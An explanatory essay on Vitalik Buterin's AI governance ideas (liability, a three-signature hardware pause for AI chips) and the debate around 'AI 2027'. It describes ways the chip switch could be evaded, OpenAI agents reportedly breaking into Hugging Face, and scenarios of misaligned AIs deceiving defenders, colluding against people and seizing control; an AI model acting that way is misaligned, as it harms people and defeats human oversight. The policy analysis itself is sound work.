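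### What Buterin wanted from a rule

Buterin remained wary of regulation. His main example was SB-1047, a 2024 California bill that the governor vetoed. It would have required safety tests for AI models that cost more than $100 million to train, or more than $10 million to adapt from an existing model. Buterin disagreed with the many critics who called it a threat to open source, because the thresholds were so high that even Meta's large open model Llama 3 probably fell below them.

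He thought the bill's main fault was that it fitted only the AI of its day. By the end of 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a leading model, V3, for about $6 million, counting only the final training run and not earlier research and experiments. Companies were also starting to use more of their computing power to run models, so the models could reason for longer before answering, and a limit on training costs doesn't cover that.

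He was also concerned about militaries, which he thinks are the most likely to cause a disaster with superintelligent AI. Yet governments normally exempt their own militaries, and the companies that work closely with them, from safety rules. He therefore looked for measures that would still make sense after the technology changed and would leave as little room as possible for exemptions.

### Liability

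Buterin's first choice was liability, which lets people who are harmed sue whoever is responsible. The law could hold an AI's users liable, or the companies that offer it as a service (deployers), or the companies that build it (developers). He prefers to start with users, because they decide what the AI does. Users who can be sued will want AI that does only what they intend, and he compares such tools to "mecha suits for the human mind". He also expects fewer side effects this way, because a developer who is liable for every customer's actions has a reason to demand identity documents, keep code secret and refuse service to whole regions.

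The usual objection to holding users liable is that many are poor or anonymous, so nobody could collect damages from them. Buterin replies that the average customer of an AI company is neither, and that companies will compete to sell products that don't get customers sued. He still thinks deployers and developers should bear some of the liability. He suggests that developers who keep control of what they build should have to use some of that control, say 20 percent, for public purposes, as a kind of tax. A developer who gives a model away would have a smaller obligation. Buterin thought this was manageable because the most powerful models would probably stay closed. Open models now trail the frontier by only a few months in cybersecurity, so the smaller obligation for their developers matters more than it seemed to in January 2025.

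His most original idea is to make people liable if an AI takes over their equipment, for example by hacking, and uses it in a catastrophe. Data centers, laboratories and factories would then have a reason to secure their machines before any attack. The rule fits d/acc well because nobody has to decide in advance which AI systems are dangerous, and each owner can choose the protection that suits its equipment.

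Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that better security costs a data center $1 million a year and lowers the annual chance of a hijacking that does $10 billion of damage by 0.02 percentage points. The expected damage falls by $2 million a year, so an owner liable for all of it should buy the protection. But an owner with only $100 million can't lose more than that. The protection saves that owner only $20,000 a year on average, so the owner won't buy it. Lawmakers could require insurance, as they do for drivers. Insurers would then inspect the equipment and charge careless owners more, though small hospitals and water utilities might struggle to pay.

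When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI was the developer, deployer and user at once, so it would have been the obvious company to sue. But if the agents had gone on to use Hugging Face's servers in a catastrophe, Buterin's rule would have made Hugging Face share liability as the owner of the equipment, even though it was the victim of the hack. That seems harsh, but the rule might work because a company that stores other people's models can do more than almost anyone to keep intruders out.

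Liability has a more basic limit, because after a large enough catastrophe there would be no courts and nobody to sue. It can prevent such an event only indirectly, by punishing smaller failures of the same kind. Buterin also admits that liability doesn't solve the problem of militaries and others who are above the law.

### Three signatures a week

If something stronger were needed, Buterin would build a "soft pause" into hardware. He wants the world to be able to cut its available computing power by about 90 to 99 percent for one to two years at a critical moment. In its simplest form, his scheme would work like this:

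1. Each industrial AI chip comes with a tamper-resistant security chip that can recognize the signatures of three major international bodies. At least one body has no ties to a military.
2. Every week, each body signs a message that names the week but no particular chip or owner.
3. The AI chip receives the three signed messages, checks them and runs for another week.
4. If any signature is missing, the chip stops.

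The message names no device, so the same three signatures work on every chip in the world. The bodies can't approve a hospital's chips and refuse a university's, or keep one army's chips running while the others stop. Buterin contrasts this with a pause that relies on laws, where each government would face pressure to exempt its own military.

If the signed messages can stay secret, all three bodies could keep signing during a pause and give the messages only to one favored user, whose chips would run while everyone else's stopped. Chips could prevent this by requiring a zero-knowledge proof that the signatures had been published on a blockchain, where anyone could copy them, which Buterin mentions as an option. The security chip would also need a reliable clock. If it only counted running time, an owner could store chips for fifty weeks, save the unused messages and then use them to run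 the chips for fifty weeks of the pause.

Withholding the signatures stops every chip that has the lock, so whether a pause cuts the world's computing power by 90 to 99 percent depends on how much of that power comes from locked chips. Buterin excludes consumer devices because he doesn't want "spy chips or kill switches" in laptops, or harsh measures against small countries. He expects the nuisance of connecting once a week to discourage extending the scheme to home computers.

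Old chips are a bigger gap. If the world's AI computing power doubles every year and every new industrial chip has the lock, chips made before the rule would still provide half of the total after one year, 10 percent after about 3.3 years and 1 percent after about 6.6. If superintelligence arrives in five years, the rule would have to take effect within about a year and a half to reach even the lower end of Buterin's range in time.

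Vitalik Buterin believes that a year of "wartime mode" can easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work. Covid vaccines are a fair test of this. They took less than a year to develop, while a new vaccine often takes around ten, which suggests a factor nearer ten than a hundred. The pause would also take AI away from the people building defenses, because the scheme allows no exemptions, even for vaccine designers or engineers who use AI to repair software. d/acc relies on AI to speed up protection, so a pause is most useful if the defenses have already been designed and people mainly need time to install them.

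Buterin calls liability and the pause "temporary stopgaps" because in five years a laptop will probably be able to do whatever a supercomputer can do today. The five-year figure is a rough guess. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by two thirds a year, it falls 243-fold in five years, while the largest clusters have more than 100,000 times the power of a laptop. At that rate, training a leading model at home would take more than five years to become possible, although running a finished one needs far less power. The pause would weaken sooner, because better methods would make up for a 90 percent cut in computing power in about 2.1 years and a 99 percent cut in about 4.2. Progress would presumably slow during a pause, as researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, but a 90 percent cut could not support a pause much longer than one to two years.

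### Who holds the switch

The scheme creates a choke point, but gives its operators much less power than most choke points do. Whoever runs Starlink can see roughly where a dish is and cut off one army while serving its enemy. The three bodies would learn nothing about who used the chips and could not cut off one user without stopping everyone. That removes most of the reason to abuse the switch against a particular opponent. Unlike MAGIC, the scheme also gives no one a monopoly on advanced AI, so it should appeal to the people who chose delay in Buterin's polls.

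Power to stop the chips would still be concentrated, since any of the three bodies could do it alone. This protects people if two of them are corrupt or reckless and the third is honest. But a single body could also threaten to withhold its signature until it got money or a political concession. Hospitals, banks and power companies that had come to rely on AI would put heavy pressure on governments to give in. Countries with many unlocked chips would lose less from a shutdown than others, so they might welcome one.

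Accidents could be as much of a problem as blackmail. For example, if each body independently failed to sign in 1 percent of weeks because of a strike, a hack or a dispute, all three would sign in about 97 percent of weeks. The chance of at least one accidental lapse within a year would be 1 − 0.99¹⁵⁶, or about 79 percent.

Requiring only two of the three signatures would cut that to about 1.5 percent, but then no single body could call a pause. A better fix would be to let each signature last four weeks, so that a body would have to miss four weeks in a row before the chips stopped. However, a deliberate pause could then take up to four weeks to begin, which could be too long if an AI were already doing damage.

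Buterin doesn't name the three bodies, and suitable ones would be hard to find. In the same essay he wrote that powerful actors had become more openly selfish and less willing to cooperate. A commenter on his later work pointed out that any permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto a binding AI treaty. A similar veto in one of the signing bodies would have different effects depending on the default. Any one of the five members could shut down the world's AI chips if the body signed only when all five agreed, or block a pause if it signed automatically unless all five agreed to stop.

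### How much of this existed by 2026

At the start of 2026, no chipmaker was selling AI chips with such a switch, though some of the parts existed. Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, already included hardware that lets a chip prove to a remote computer that it is genuine and runs approved software. Intel had sold server processors with features that stayed locked until the customer paid for them. Chips can therefore check a signature before performing a function, and Buterin's scheme would require such a check for a chip to run at all.

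Governments were more interested in locating chips than in pausing them. The Chip Security Act, which the US senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way of confirming their location. In December, Reuters reported that Nvidia had built optional software that does this by timing messages between a chip and Nvidia's servers. If a reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometers from the server, because light travels only 3,000 kilometers in that time. Buterin lists location checks and a register of chips among the existing proposals for making a pause possible, although they would only help inspectors find chips, not stop them from running.

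There was strong resistance to anything that could stop AI chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips had hidden ways to track or disable them. Nvidia denied it and argued publicly that kill switches would be a gift to hackers. Buterin's design partly answers the hacking objection, since a thief who stole one body's key couldn't use it to stop any chips, or to run any without the other two signatures. But a flaw in the lock itself might appear in every chip, so someone who found it could shut them all down or let them all run without signatures.

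A country can also make chips without the lock, and China has its own AI chipmakers, such as Huawei. Buterin hopes that random inspections would catch cheating. Inspectors could only check the data centers they knew about, so a treaty would also need chip factories to account for the chips they make. The scheme depends on a bottleneck, because only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, but d/acc usually treats bottlenecks as a danger.

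### Equal limits or one country's lead

The United States has limited AI hardware mostly through export controls, which Buterin describes as trusting our side but not the other. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, took this approach furthest, proposing that the United States race to a decisive lead and then more or less force China to sign a protocol limiting how much AI it may run. Buterin objects that both countries could hurry through the riskiest stage of development, and that the winner could end up dominating everybody else. If people have to accept limits, he would rather have the same limits for everyone and do "the hard work of actually trying to cooperate".

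Barnett and Scher reach a similar judgment from a different starting point. They rated how much risk each of four broad approaches would carry:

| Approach | AI escapes control | Misuse | War | Permanent bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Off Switch, then a halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| American project to dominate AI | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation, as today | High | High | Medium | Medium |
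| Countries threaten to sabotage each other's AI | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings come from two people who already favor a halt, so they aren't independent evidence for one. Even so, the two give their preferred plan a medium risk of the outcome that Buterin fears most. They also want a longer halt than he does, lasting until researchers were confident that they could continue safely, possibly for decades. Somebody would have to enforce it the whole time. A pause of one or two years would give its enforcers less time to gain the powers of a government.

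Aschenbrenner's plan still has the practical advantage that the United States can start it on its own. Equal limits need China's agreement, and a country that is ahead has more to lose by accepting them. If the leader has ten times as much computing power, cutting both sides by 90 percent leaves the ratio unchanged. But under the signature scheme, each side would keep its unlocked chips, and the leader's rival might have more of them. The leader would want good evidence about its rival's old and hidden chips before signing.

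### The reply to "AI 2027"

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published "AI 2027", a scenario in which companies develop superhuman AI by 2027. In the worse of its two endings, the United States is too worried about China to slow down. In mid-2030, a superintelligent AI secretly infects nearly everyone with engineered germs, triggers the germs with a chemical spray and hunts down the survivors with drones. Buterin replied in July, and Kokotajlo (2025) reposted the reply with his comments in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*.

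Buterin expected AI to advance more slowly than in the scenario, but he objected mainly to the leading AI gaining almost godlike powers while everyone else's defenses hardly improve. In the same scenario, medicine cures cancer and even aging by 2029, and he found it implausible that such a world would have no better protection against germs. The risk of an attack failing partway would also deter an AI that already held a strong position, because it would have more to lose.

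For biology he multiplied three effects. Better air might cut transmission by a factor of 4, fast warnings that lead infected people to isolate by a factor of 3, and a stronger immune response by a factor of 1.5. Together they would cut transmission 18-fold, enough to stop even measles, in which each case infects about 12 to 18 others when nobody is immune. But trials so far suggest that filtered air cuts transmission by perhaps a quarter at best. The combined cut would then be only 6-fold, and a disease that starts at 15 infections per case would still spread at 2.5.

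Buterin argued that developers with strong AI could find nearly all the bugs in critical code before releasing it. He cited a decline in bugs per thousand lines of code, but the figures came from an AI-generated survey, which is thin evidence. He added that if 100 million copies of a superintelligent AI couldn't write secure code, people should doubt that the AI was so powerful. To help people resist persuasion by a more capable AI, he wanted everyone to have a local AI that was loyal to them and could check its claims.

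Kokotajlo agreed with much of this, including the danger of building a single dominant AI, but his main objection was about who would build the defenses. In his scenario, the leading companies absorb or crush their rivals in 2028, so almost all new technology comes from AIs that already share the wrong goals. Those AIs could fund many showy defensive projects and leave out the ones that would stop them. He also thought a six-month lead would probably be too large for defenders to overcome. Tom Davidson, an AI researcher, answered that six months matters less if an attacker needs years to build robots and factories. Another researcher, Lukas Finnveden, warned that several misaligned AIs might cooperate against people and divide the gains.

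This is the strongest objection to d/acc in a world with superintelligence, because Buterin's defenses depend on a second-best AI that is both trustworthy and close behind the best one. Better filters and verified code would help only if people built them before they had to rely on an AI they couldn't trust. That is a reason to pause early, while people can still judge the work for themselves.

Buterin wrote that superintelligent AI would be less risky if it arrived in 10 years rather than 3, and less risky still in 30. He thought a treaty on the most advanced hardware was probably the least intrusive and most reliable way to slow it. Many of the tools for securing computers would also help inspectors verify the treaty, so work on cyber defense could support a pause. He insisted that militaries must not be exempt, because progress that continued only in secret military programs might make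 the danger worse.

Buterin also thought it risky to treat open-source AI as bad by default, because defense becomes hopeless mainly when one developer gets far ahead. But he didn't think releasing a model openly justified pushing the frontier faster. Kokotajlo agreed about open source but disagreed with Buterin's advice to "armor the sheep" instead of hunting the wolves. He pointed out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, not by giving everybody body armor. Buterin had conceded this limit in 2023.

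### Slowing the race in 2026

In February 2026 Buterin was still writing mainly about the direction of AI development. Coinspeaker's *Vitalik Buterin Outlines Ethereum's Strategic Role in the Future of AI Infrastructure* (2026) quotes his preference for "choosing a positive direction rather than embracing undifferentiated acceleration of the arrow". He wanted people to run models privately on their own machines and use cryptography to check how AI systems behave. Francis (2026) reported in *Crypto Bubble Check* that by November Buterin was also backing a slowdown in the race to build AI data centers.

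Many voters had just taken a similar position. On 3 November, people in 10 American states voted on 41 local measures about data centers and rejected the centers in all but one, according to The Straits Times' *The great data centre slowdown has begun*. Democrats who had promised to pause or restrain data centers won the governors' races in Texas, Ohio and Georgia. Three days later, more than 100 groups began protests in 15 European countries. The voters complained about electricity bills, water, pollution and secretive deals with local officials, so they weren't necessarily worried about superintelligence.

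Local votes are a far more decentralized way to slow AI than three signatures, since each community decides for itself and nobody can stop the whole world's chips. They are also much weaker. If AI computing power would otherwise double every year and opposition cut its growth to 50 percent a year, there would be 2.25 times today's amount after two years instead of 4 times, or about 44 percent less. Even if construction stopped completely, existing chips would keep running, so the reduction after two years would be 75 percent, still short of Buterin's 90 percent. Companies could also build elsewhere. But a construction slowdown needs no new hardware or treaty, and it has already begun.

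Other proposals in 2026 relied on governments and companies. "AI 2040", the sequel to "AI 2027", recommends that the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41* compares this to the early 2023 calls for a pause, but objects mostly to the scenario's economic projections, in which output grows 50 percent in 2032 and employment eventually falls to 12 percent. The length of the delay is more relevant to Buterin. A pause of a year or two might be long enough to install existing defenses, while a delay until 2040 would also leave time to invent new ones.

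*AI #197*, by thezvi, reported that by December Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had published a second essay on pacing the frontier, with five elements that he wanted in AI legislation. OpenAI suggested a way to measure progress so that people could pace it, and shared the "perplexity" of its base models over time, a score for how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. A lower score means a better model, so perplexity follows ability more closely than the training costs in SB-1047 did. But a base model hasn't yet had the further training that teaches it to reason and use tools, so a limit based on perplexity alone could miss abilities that a model gains later, much as a limit on training costs misses what a model can do with more time to think.
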